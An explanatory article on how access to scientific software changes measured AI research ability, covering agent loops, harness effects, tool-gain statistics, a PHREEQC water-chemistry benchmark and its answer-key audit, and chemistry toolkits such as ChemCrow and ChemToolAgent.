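# Scientific Software Access and the Measurement of AI Research Capability

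## Scientific tools, agents and tests

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to what they are given. Companies, universities and governments test how much scientific work these models can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In many benchmarks the model has only the question and what it learned in training. In others it can also use scientific software, such as a literature search, a gene database or a simulation of water chemistry. The same model can get very different marks with and without this software. To judge an AI system's research ability from its score, a reader therefore needs to know whether it had such software and how much of the score came from using it.

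### The agent loop

A language model can only write text, so engineers place it in a loop with ordinary software that can carry out its requests. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this loop that later scientific systems have adopted. The model first writes a thought, a short passage of reasoning about what to do next. It then writes an action, a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a program and its input. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text as an observation. The model uses this extended text to write its next thought, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. A language model running in such a loop is an agent, and a tool is any program, database, search service or instrument that the agent can call.

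In *ReAct*, the context at step *t* is the list of observations *o* and actions *a* so far, c<sub>t</sub> = (o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>), and the model uses this context to assign a probability to each possible next action. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions to include any piece of language, which it calls a thought. An ordinary action, such as a search, acts on something outside the model and returns an observation, whereas a thought only adds text to the context. Thinking for longer can therefore draw out and rearrange information the model already has, but information from outside can enter only through an ordinary action.

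A biologist might give a model a DNA sequence 3,000 bases long and ask for its GC content, the share of the bases that are G or C. Without tools, the model must calculate this from the text alone. Models process text in chunks that often span several letters, and *CharBench*, a 2025 test of letter-by-letter tasks, describes this mismatch as a common conjecture about why they struggle with single characters. A count is also hard to track because every letter can change the total and no letter records it. For that reason, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting on strings of identical items. They found that exact counting fails beyond some finite length.

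With a tool that runs code, one turn of the loop is enough. The thought is that Python can do the counting. The action is a single line:

`(seq.count("G") + seq.count("C")) / len(seq)`

The observation is a number, say 0.412, and the model reports 41.2%. The line works for a sequence of any length, provided `seq` holds the right letters. If the model has to retype 3,000 letters into its program, it may drop a few, and the code will then compute the GC content of the wrong sequence. Reading the letters from a file avoids this. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biology research tasks, presents some of its sequence questions in three versions: with the sequence in the question, in a file, or left out so that the agent has to fetch it. All three versions involve the same biology but differ in what the agent has to do.

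A correct answer in the tool version is evidence that the model understood what GC content is, wrote working code and read the result correctly, but not that it can count.

### What the tools supply

Code execution is the most general tool family. It lets a model do exact arithmetic and lets an agent process data files far too large to read as text.

A chemistry library such as RDKit takes a molecule written as a line of characters (ethanol is `CCO`) and computes its weight or finds its reactive groups. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemistry agent with 29 tools, sorted into general, molecule and reaction tools. Some of them come from ChemCrow, an earlier agent with 18 tools. Toolkits of this sort mix calculations, such as molecular weight, with neural network predictions, such as side effects, that are sometimes wrong. Both may reach the agent as a plain line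 of text.

Simulators compute the behaviour of a physical or chemical system from an input file. PHREEQC, for instance, works out which minerals dissolve or settle out of a given water. It always returns the same output for the same input file and table of chemical constants. A simulator solves sets of equations whose results nobody could calculate by hand or recall, but it does not check whether the input file describes the right problem. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, distinguishes this from everyday tool use because a small mistake in the settings of a physics simulation can make the result scientifically invalid, while a routine web search tolerates mistakes better.

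Literature search and databases supply facts that a model may lack, because its training stops at some date and it may retain little of what appears only once or twice in the training text. A search service returns passages of prose, which the agent still has to read and judge. A database returns records filed under exact identifiers, and the hard part is finding the right record among many with similar names. For example, PubChem holds records of chemical compounds, and the program BLAST matches a DNA or protein sequence against collections of known sequences.

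Laboratory instruments can produce experimental results that no text yet contains. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories in which programs control robotic arms, liquid handlers and spectrometers, and an agent can write those programs. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, could send experiments to a remotely operated laboratory this way. Much scientific software, however, has no programming interface, only a graphical one. An agent can operate this software by receiving screenshots and sending back mouse clicks and keystrokes.

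Many of these tools also contain expertise, as cwagen argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*. The blogger develops simulation software for a living and admits to the bias. In the essay's example, before simulating a drug molecule sitting in a protein, someone has to add the hydrogen atoms missing from the protein's structure file, choose the equations for the forces between atoms, and decide how long the system should settle. A good model can often work all this out by trial and error, but a purpose-built tool already includes these choices, which saves time and gives the agent an outside check on its reasoning. Testing an agent with such a tool is closer to how a working chemist would use the agent, but part of the credit for a correct result belongs to the people who set the tool's defaults.

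### Wrappers and harnesses

An agent almost never uses a tool directly. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes a chain of four parts: the agent, a wrapper, an API and the tool. The API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that the tool's owner accepts from other programs. The wrapper is the code that passes the agent's request to the tool and returns the result in a form the model can read. It also makes the model aware that the tool exists. On *ToolUniverse* (2025), a platform that connects models to scientific tools, it does this with a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts.

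Data can be lost at each step between a database and an agent. A database's website may show a field that its API omits, or the API may return the field and the wrapper may discard it. The agent then receives a reply that looks complete but lacks the field. If the agent then answers wrongly, no one can tell from the score alone which step was at fault.

The harness is the software that runs the agent through the test. It consists of the loop, the instructions, the wrappers and the limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which lets the model act, from an evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks and grades the results. The model being tested encounters both at once, so one word can cover both. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the agent harness to three procedures. One selects the text sent to the model at each step, another carries out the model's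 requests and updates the state of the task, and the third stops the run.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how many decisions this involves. It tests agents on water-chemistry questions with the simulator described above. The agent has four tools, which write a file, read a file, list files and run PHREEQC. It gets a separate workspace for each question and at most 24 steps. At the end it must write a file containing one letter, A to D, and a missing or unreadable file counts as wrong. An agent that ran the right simulation but used up its steps before writing the file would score the same as one that did not know how to begin.

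### Question formats and the tool-free exam

Those one-letter answers come from multiple-choice items, in which the test-taker picks from listed options. In an open-response item, the agent has to produce the answer itself, such as a number, a name, a DNA sequence or a laboratory plan. Multiple choice is easy to mark, but test-takers can gain marks by guessing or by eliminating wrong options. If a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of four-option items and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a model that knows 40% of the answers scores about 55%. Options also reduce the precision needed, because a rough estimate may be enough to pick the right number out of four. Open-response items remove both kinds of help but are harder to mark. Several primers (the short DNA strands that start the copying of a gene) may work equally well for one job, so Laurent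 and colleagues wrote programs that check whether a proposed design would work, instead of comparing it with one stored answer.

The best-known tool-free science exam is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions. "Google-proof" refers to a test on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results: skilled non-experts with free use of the web spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 65% for experts in the field and 25% for blind guessing. Rein and colleagues thus had a sort of tool score for humans from the outset, and they used it to show that a search engine was little help to people without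 the background.

Testers usually run GPQA by giving a model each question with its four options and recording the letter it chooses. They can add tools, as Yu and colleagues did for the chemistry questions, but the exam does not require them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, and the test now does little to separate the leading models. Laurent and colleagues put GPQA among the static tests that capture knowledge but leave out the applied work of research. That description is fair, because no GPQA question requires the model to find a file, run a program or notice that a result looks wrong.

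### What a tool score measures

A no-tool score is a model's result on a set of items without tools, and a tool score is its result on the same items with a stated set of tools. The tool gain is the tool score minus the no-tool score, in percentage points. If a model answers 40 of 100 items correctly without tools and 70 with them, the tool gain is 30 points. The model may get some of the original 40 wrong when it has tools, so some researchers also report retention, the share of items answered correctly without tools that are still answered correctly with them.

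The size of a gain also depends on the question format, so equal gains on tests with different formats do not mean equal improvement. Under the guessing model above, a rise in *k* from 40% to 80% adds 40 points on open items but only 30 on four-option items, where the score goes from 55% to 85%.

The no-tool score depends on the instructions and on whether the model must answer at once or may reason in writing first, so it does not measure the model alone. The gain from adding tools is also hard to interpret, because an agent gets the loop, extra instructions and many more steps in which to work, as well as the tools. For this reason, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues include an intermediate condition in which the model reasons at length but has no simulator. If the model does as well there as the full agent does, the gain should not be attributed to the simulator.

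The tool score raises the larger difficulty, since it belongs to a model and a harness together. *MedicalHarness* treats the variation in such scores as having four parts: one from the model, one from the harness, one from the particular pairing, and one from chance differences between repeated runs. The third of these is the least intuitive. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
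|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The two models have the same average score, and both score higher with Harness 2, by 20 points on average. If the effects of model and harness were additive, both models would score 55% with Harness 1 and 75% with Harness 2. Model A scores 5 points above that prediction with Harness 1 and 5 below it with Harness 2, and the reverse is true of Model B. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the additive prediction in the same way from the rate at which runs finish properly, and calls the difference an interaction residual. A laboratory with only Harness 1 would report that Model A is better, and one with only Harness 2 would report that Model B is better, without either making a measurement error.

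When two models take the same test in the same harness, with the same tools and limits, the difference between their scores can still be attributed to the models, but only for that harness. Testing one model in two harnesses shows the effect of the harnesses on that model. Broader conclusions require varying both the model and the harness. Testers can also easily check how much of the work the model does by replacing it with a simple script that follows fixed rules, as *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does for an existing benchmark. If the script scores about as well as the models, the scores reflect the harness rather than the models.

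A single published tool score shows only how one combination of model, tools, wrappers and limits performed. That may be enough for a buyer of that exact system, but the score is hard for anyone else to use without more detail. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends that reports give at least the model version, the harness, what the tools were allowed to do, the rules on retries and time limits, and the computing environment.

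## Comparing a model with and without a simulator

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, the water-chemistry test from the previous section, gives each model the same 200 questions with and without a simulator. Geochemists wrote the questions around 21 simulated situations, such as a mineral dissolving in water at a given temperature. Most answers are a single number that PHREEQC computes, such as the pH after a dose of acid, and a few are a name, a count or a comparison. Nobody could do these calculations from memory, so the test shows unusually clearly what a simulator adds.

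### Three ways to take the test

In the direct condition, the model must reply with only a single letter. In the chain-of-thought condition, it first writes out its reasoning, still without tools. In the tool condition, it has the four tools and 24 steps described earlier, and it must write a PHREEQC input file, run it, find the right number in the simulator's output and submit its answer.

Those reports can reach 846,800 characters, and developers pay for the text a model reads. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues therefore ran the tool condition in two versions. The inline version pastes the report into the model's text and cuts out the middle if the report is longer than 100,000 characters. The outline version saves the report to a file and gives the agent a list of section headings with line numbers, which it uses to choose which lines to open. The table shows the percentage of the 200 questions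 each model got right.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Simulator, outline | Simulator, inline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

Longer reasoning made little difference, raising four models' scores and lowering two, by at most 8 points. Sonnet wrote about 140 times as much text as in the direct condition and gained 6 points, while GPT-5.1 wrote 29 times as much and lost 4. With the outline version of the simulator, every model except Gemini 3 Flash scored between 15.0 points (GPT-5.1) and 41.5 points (Opus) higher than the better of its two no-tool scores.

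Guessing can explain most of the no-tool scores. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team with one new member, used a version of the test with no answer options, so the model had to supply the number itself. On 145 such questions, GPT-5.4 got 1.4% right answering directly, 2.8% with written reasoning and 59.3% with the simulator. The guessing formula from the previous section gives nearly the same result for direct answers. GPT-5.4 scored 25.9% answering directly on the follow-up's corrected multiple-choice questions, which implies that it knew (25.9 − 25)/75, or about 1.2%, of the answers.

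GPT-5.4 chose B on 109 of the 200 questions, although B was correct on only 47. It scored lower than the 31.5% it would have got by answering A every time.

### Kept, gained and lost

A tool gain is a net figure, and the same gain can come from very different changes underneath. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues therefore sort the questions by comparing each model's direct answers with its answers in the tool condition. A kept item is right both times, a gained item is right only with the tool, and a lost item is right only without it. For Opus with the outline version, the counts are:

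| | Right with simulator | Wrong with simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without | 70 kept | 14 lost | 84 |
| Wrong without | 97 gained | 19 | 116 |
| Total | 167 | 33 | 200 |

The tool gain is (97 − 14)/200, or 41.5 points. Retention is kept/(kept + lost), so 70/84, or 83.3%.

Because both columns describe the same questions, a test of whether the gain could be chance should use the pairs. McNemar's test does this. It ignores the 89 questions on which the two conditions agree and asks whether the other 111 split more unevenly than a fair coin would. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which *b* and *c* are the two kinds of change:

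χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|97 − 14| − 1)² / (97 + 14) = 82²/111 ≈ 60.6

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 60.6 essentially never would. GPT-5.1 gained 62 items and lost 32, which gives a value of 8.9. Chance would produce a value that high only about 3 times in 1,000. The formula becomes unreliable when few items change, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, switches to an exact calculation below 25 changed items.

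McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent, but about ten questions share each simulated situation, and an agent that misunderstands the situation may miss them all. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues therefore resampled whole situations. Opus still scores much higher with the simulator, averaging 84.8% (95% interval 77.3% to 91.5%), than without it, averaging 43.9% (36.6% to 52.8%).

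The losses are harder to interpret. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues argue that the tool loop turns ability the model already had into errors, and they report retention as low as 56.4%. But suppose that a right answer in the direct condition were pure luck. It would then carry no information about how the agent does on that question with the simulator, and retention would simply equal the tool score. That is close to what happened:

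| Model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Retention | Tool score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 97 | 14 | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 104 | 10 | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 110 | 19 | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 77 | 24 | 56.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 62 | 32 | 59.0% | 54.0% |

Opus lost 14 items, about as many as the 13.9 expected from luck alone. So most of these items were probably lucky guesses that the agent did not repeat.

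Random variation between runs adds to the count. When Zhang, Qomi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with the simulator four times, its score ranged from 48.0% to 55.5%. It got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. A single run of each condition therefore can't show whether the simulator made the model miss a question or the result changed by chance. Repeating both conditions would separate the simulator's effect from random variation.

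Retention is more informative when the model actually knows the answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), models answered 2,945 trials correctly in a baseline condition, but 1,056 of those answers became wrong when an unnecessary tool was available. Many of these failures involved no tool call. One model correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, in the baseline condition, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Yu and colleagues' ChemToolAgent also did worse than the model without tools on chemistry exam questions, which resemble these trials much more than they resemble PHREEQC problems.

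### Rankings change with the tool

GPT-5.1 scores 39% to Sonnet's 37% in the direct condition, but 54% to Sonnet's 84% with the simulator. Two models with nearly equal scores without the tool can therefore be 30 points apart with it. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.1 knows more geochemistry while Sonnet is better with software, because GPT-5.1's direct lead is only four questions, well within chance, and Sonnet leads by 43% to 35% when the models may write out their reasoning. Across all six models, the direct scores fall within 15 points of each other, while the outline scores spread over 60.

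Sonnet rose from fourth place in the direct condition to first with the simulator, and GPT-5.4 rose from last to third.

Changing the harness can reorder models too. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues compared their own harness with the coding agents sold by the models' developers, using a random 50 of the questions. Sonnet scored 80% in the research harness and 60% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored 72% in the research harness and 86% in OpenAI's Codex. Sonnet therefore led by 8 points in the research harness but trailed by 26 when each model ran in its developer's agent. Part of this reversal is unrelated to the tools, because Codex ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to medium while the research harness left the reasoning level unset, and half of Claude Code's 20 errors were runs that ended without an answer.

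The wording of a question can matter more when models can use tools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six small open models the same questions in five wordings and measured how far the gap between each pair of models moved. On questions about molecules, the gap typically moved by 17 points when the models could call a tool, but by only 2 when the prompt included the tool's answer. The difference came mostly from whether a model called the tool. When asked how many heavy atoms a molecule had, Qwen3-8B used the counting tool under four wordings and was right each time, but under the fifth it tried to count in prose and got the answer wrong. The effect shrank or vanished with a different tool description or the models' built-in calling format, which is another reason to treat a ranking as specific to the harness used.

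### Why Gemini 3 Flash scored lower with the simulator

Gemini 3 Flash fell from 40.5%, its better no-tool score, to 23.5% with the outline version. In 117 of the 200 runs it used up its 24 steps without giving an answer, and in another 32 the grader could not read its answer. Of the 50 answers the grader could mark, 47 were right.

The agent used most of its step budget navigating the outline. It typically made nine reads to find its way through a report, compared with two in the inline version. With the inline version, it finished twice as many questions and scored 47.0%. The agent also lost credit in 30 of the follow-up's runs on its 158 questions because it stated its answer in a chat message and never wrote the answer file. The 23.5% score therefore mainly measures whether the agent could finish and file an answer within this harness's limits. Even with unlimited steps, the model might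 not reach 94%, since the questions it finished were probably the easier ones.

A model can also score lower with a tool than without one even when it finishes every question. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) split this change into stages, using school arithmetic problems padded with related but useless text. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% by reasoning alone. Asking it to write in the format of tool calls, with no tools, lowered this to 86.8%. Letting it make calls that returned nothing useful lowered it to 48.8%, and a working calculator raised it to 76.6%. The model scored 27.8 points higher with the working calculator than with the dummy one, but still 14.1 points lower than by reasoning alone.

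The third figure probably exaggerates how much the calling procedure itself lowers scores, because a model that sends its arithmetic to a broken calculator also doesn't get the results it needs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar control, in which every tool returned "no information". This changed scores on their molecule questions by no more than 10 points in either direction, while the working tools added 23 to 56. The effect of the calling procedure clearly varies a lot between tasks. On easy arithmetic, a tool helps so little that the procedure does more harm than the tool does good, whereas a model has almost no chance of answering a PHREEQC question without the program.

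### Checking the answer key

All of these scores depend on the stored answers being right. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues re-ran all 200 questions in PHREEQC, without adjusting the inputs to fit the stored answers and without using any model's results. They kept 158 questions and dropped 42. Of those 42, 17 depended on values that changed with the simulator's numerical settings, nine left out units, four did not specify which part of the system they referred to, and three were missing the sentence that asked the question. Only one had a plainly incorrect stored answer. The person who wrote the questions reviewed all 42 and agreed that each was defective.

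A fifth of the test was therefore unsound, even though experts had written it and other experts had reviewed it. The errors also lowered tool scores more than direct scores. An agent that computes the right value loses a mark when the answer key is wrong, while a guesser is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. Counting only the 158 sound questions raises Sonnet's tool score from 84.0% to 91.8% but its direct score only from 37.0% to 38.0%, so its gain from the tool grows from 47.0 to 53.8 points. The models keep essentially the same order, so the July paper's broad findings stand.

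### Build, exposure and closure

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse with the outline than with the inline report, by 9.5 and 7.5 points. The July paper attributed this to weaker models being unable to navigate a long, structured file. However, its only evidence was final answers and some cases read by hand, and a wrong answer does not show where the run went wrong.

PHREEQC offers a way to find out, because anyone with the same frozen database can repeat a run exactly. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues re-ran every input file the agents had written, 11,007 simulator calls in total. They also searched everything that each agent had received back from its tools. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, this lets a program answer three questions about each run, with no human or model as judge:

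- Build: did any of the agent's own simulations print the correct value?
- Exposure: if so, did that value reach the agent?
- Closure: if it did, did the agent choose the matching option?

One question shows how a run can pass the first two and fail the third. The task is to find the pH of pure water with a small dose of sulfuric acid after the first step. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745, and the correct one is 2.751. GPT-5.1 wrote a correct input file that also had PHREEQC write the pH to a second, shorter file of the agent's own design, as PHREEQC users often do. The pH appeared as 2.751 in the simulator's main report and as 2.75065 in the short file. The agent opened only the short file and answered 2.750, because it cut off the last two digits instead of rounding up to 2.751.

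Build and exposure therefore succeeded, but closure failed. Few pH measurements in the field could distinguish the two options, but the test counts only one as correct.

With the outline, the three GPT models never saw any part of the main report in 42% to 60% of their runs, and in most runs they read files they had defined themselves. When rounding the longer number gave the right option but truncating it gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Sonnet in 1 of 35.

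Multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the value, saw it and used it. For GPT-5.2, this is 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953, or about 60%, with the inline report and 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824, or about 47%, with the outline. The build rate hardly changes, so the model set up the chemistry about as well in both cases, and the closure rate falls the most. The full score also includes correct answers the agent gave without seeing the value, mostly by guessing the nearest option.

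Two experiments support this reading. In one, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 right after its first successful simulation on 131 questions, then continued from that point three times with the report inline and three times with the outline. It answered 71.2% correctly with the inline report and 61.8% with the outline, so the loss appears even when the simulation is identical. In the other, they changed the instructions. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, and they still cut off digits in about seven of ten such cases. Closure reached about 99% when the researchers told them that the main report was the authoritative file and explained why. GPT-5.1's score rose from 53.8% to 61.7% and GPT-5.2's from 63.3% to 66.8%.

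The follow-up found that the weaker models often never opened the report, so the earlier explanation, that they got lost in it, was mostly wrong. In the 30 losses that the researchers read by hand, the agent had gone to the wrong section once. GPT-5.4 also often failed to open the report, but this wasn't visible in its overall score because it happened to build more correct simulations with the outline. With the added instruction, GPT-5.4 reached 81.6%, about 8 points above its earlier scores in either version.

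This revision concerns the two ways of delivering the report and does not explain the items lost between the direct and tool conditions. The cases read by hand do, however, support the suspicion that chance strongly affects such counts. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 answered 24 questions correctly inline but incorrectly with the outline. In 15 of these, the outline run failed to build the right simulation. In seven of those 15, the inline run had also failed to build it, but picked the right option because it was the nearest to its result.

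### The case for keeping a no-tool score

One reason to report a no-tool score for a test like this one, even though much of it was guessing, is that it takes far fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) to measure. Sonnet read about 37,000 tokens to answer all 200 questions directly and about 22 million to answer them with the simulator, nearly 600 times as many.

The score is also easy to repeat, because another laboratory needs only the questions and a short instruction and doesn't have to match a simulator version, wrapper or step limit. It comes closer than any tool score to measuring the model alone, although the instruction still affects the result. GPT-5.4 gained 8 points just from being allowed to reason in writing, and Opus reasoned at length even when asked for a single letter.

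Without this baseline, readers can also credit a tool for results the model would have achieved alone. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, the model GLM-5.1 did at least as well without tools as with them on 656 matched questions. On the criterion that rewards citing real evidence, where a search tool should help most, it scored 19.3% without tools and 17.1% with them. Anyone who saw only the scores with tools would probably have credited the search tool. For PHREEQC, by contrast, the baseline shows that almost none of the score with the tool could have come from recall.

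However, the no-tool score is nearly useless here for measuring whether a model could help a geochemist. GPT-5.4 ranked last on it, and Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were indistinguishable.

### What one simulator and older models leave open

PHREEQC is a favourable case for this kind of study. Its output is exactly repeatable, so a program can check what each agent computed. Many simulations in physics and chemistry involve random numbers or take days to run, and re-running 11,007 such simulations would be much harder or impossible. Each question also describes the system to simulate and asks for a quantity that PHREEQC prints, so an agent never has to decide whether PHREEQC is the right program or whether the stated conditions are realistic.

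The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last printed digit, so an estimate isn't enough to choose between them, and copying digits correctly matters more than it would in most research. In the version without options, the grader accepts any value within a small tolerance. GPT-5.4 skipped the report on 97 of the 145 questions in that version, and its accuracy was only slightly lower on those than on the rest.

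For comparison, a PHREEQC user with eight years of experience, who had not written the questions, worked through 75 of the sound ones in about four and a half hours. The user got 60 right and two wrong, and left 13 blank because the simulation matched no option or the question seemed to lack information. Sonnet got 68 of the same 75 right with the outline version. This does not show that Sonnet is the better modeller, because only one person was tested and the agents had to pick an option every time, so they could gain marks by guessing, which the expert chose not to do. The expert's 13 blanks were all failures at the build stage, as were all eight of the Sonnet errors that the researchers read by hand. Such errors can be silent failures, in which a flawed input file runs normally and gives a plausible number.

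All six models are several releases old. The GPT models also ran without an explicit reasoning setting, and Zhang, Chundur and colleagues do not know whether those models would still skip the report with one. No one has published the same audit of the models that lead at the end of 2026.

With tools, newer models still correct some wrong answers and lose some right ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 1,116 questions about images and data from real experiments. Ten could search the web and run code, while Gemini 4 Argon could only search. All eleven scored higher with tools, but the gains were modest. Gemini 4 Argon rose from 54.9% to 56.1%, and Qwen3.8 Flash, which improved the most, rose from 36.6% to 45.5%. After experts reviewed the run records, Han and colleagues attributed 708 corrected answers and 250 newly wrong ones to the tools. In nearly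 half of the newly wrong answers, the agent had poorly combined what it found with the experimental evidence it already had.

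## Chemistry toolkits

PHREEQC handles one kind of problem. Chemists who design drugs or plan syntheses use dozens of smaller programs, and a chemistry toolkit wraps these so that an agent can choose among them. Nearly all the programs take or return a molecule, so the toolkit needs a way to write molecules as text.

### Molecules as text

The usual notation for molecules is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System). Atoms appear as their chemical symbols, usually without the hydrogens. Adjacent symbols are bonded, `=` and `#` mark double and triple bonds, parentheses hold a side branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Acetonitrile, a common solvent, is `CC#N`, and cyclopropane, a ring of three carbon atoms, is `C1CC1`. One extra character can make a string describe a different molecule. Many molecules also have several correct strings (`CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol),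 so toolkits include a program that converts them to one standard form.

Chemists more often use names, either everyday ones such as caffeine or systematic ones that describe the structure, such as (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol. A name converter finds the structure by looking up the name in a database or applying the naming rules. Property tools then take the SMILES string and return a calculated value, such as the molecule's weight, or a neural network's estimate, such as the molecule's chance of entering the brain from the blood.

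Reaction prediction takes the SMILES strings of the starting materials and returns the product's string. IBM's RXN for Chemistry service does this with a neural network that treats the task like translation between two languages. Retrosynthesis works backward from a desired product to possible starting materials. A synthesis planner repeats that step, searching for a route that begins with chemicals a laboratory can buy.

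### ChemCrow

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChemCrow, a system that connected 18 tools to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Besides the kinds of tools described above, ChemCrow could search the web and the literature, look up prices and patents, and check safety. When a user asked for a synthesis, it checked the molecule against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped if it found a match.

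The developers and a group of chemists wrote 14 tasks, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. In one demonstration, a user asked ChemCrow to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. The agent searched for a suitable compound, converted its name to SMILES, requested a route from the planner and sent the procedure to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory. Planned procedures often failed the laboratory's checks, for instance by using too little solvent, and the agent revised them until they passed. RoboRXN made the repellent DEET and three known catalysts, and all four syntheses gave the expected compound.

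ChemCrow also helped find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. It trained a small statistical model on data from the user and proposed a molecule to absorb at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule and found that it absorbed at 336 nanometres.

Expert chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone. But the comparison used 14 tasks written to show what the tools could do, so it can't measure how often a toolkit helps or harms across chemistry.

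### ChemToolAgent's specialised tasks

Yu and colleagues built ChemToolAgent to answer that question. They improved six of ChemCrow's tools and wrote 16 new ones, for a total of 29. They ran the agent with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and compared it with the same models reasoning in writing without tools. The specialised part of the test had 700 items, 50 from each of 14 tasks. The table gives the percentage correct on five of these tasks, and the last column gives the scores of non-chatbot models built for each task.

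| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Specialised model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to structure | 0 | 64 | 68 |
| Structure to name | 0 | 70 | 54 |
| Side effects | 44 | 70 | 70 |
| Reaction prediction | 12 | 78 | 78 |
| Retrosynthesis (one step) | 0 | 42 | 42 |

With 50 items, a score of 78% could vary by about 11 points in either direction by chance. The gains on reactions and names are far larger.

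### Tool accuracy as a ceiling

On reactions and side effects, the agent scores the same as the specialised model. Yu and colleagues and a chemist reviewed 102 errors that the GPT-4o agent made on the specialised items. They attributed over 99% of them to the tools, mainly to wrong predictions by neural networks. The agent had little room for error because it only had to recognise the task, copy the string from the question into the right tool and report the output. In a rare error of its own, it put "SMILES:" in front of the string, and the tool rejected the input.

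These scores therefore largely measure the predictors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 22% to 12% on reaction prediction without tools, but by only 80% to 78% with them. IBM's network may have seen some of the test reactions in training, but a version retrained without them scored about the same, so any overlap probably helped little.

A simple formula describes the ceiling. Let *t* be the tool's accuracy, *a* the share of its correct outputs that the agent passes on, and *b* the share of its wrong outputs that the agent repairs. The agent's score is then

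*S* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*

If the agent can't tell a wrong output from a right one, *b* is zero and *S* cannot exceed *t*. *ChemHTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case close to this. On 100 reactions, GPT-4o alone predicted 1% of the products correctly, a specialised network called Chemformer predicted 91%, and a GPT-4o agent using Chemformer predicted 89%. If *b* was zero, the agent returned about 98% of Chemformer's correct outputs. Adding a second tool, which looked up properties, lowered the agent's score to 87%. Li and colleagues then searched for better arrangements, in which one agent calls another as a tool and can check its result. The best reached 90%, just under Chemformer alone.

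The agent needs evidence from elsewhere to repair errors. On five sets of property questions, the same method raised average accuracy from 74% to 81%, while the specialised predictor alone scored 74%. *ChemHAS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures and presents the method as a way to correct the tools' mistakes. Some of the gain may come from lookup, since one of the tools retrieves recorded properties. Lookup probably also explains why ChemToolAgent beat the specialised model at naming structures, because ChemToolAgent's converter searches databases before it falls back on a neural network.

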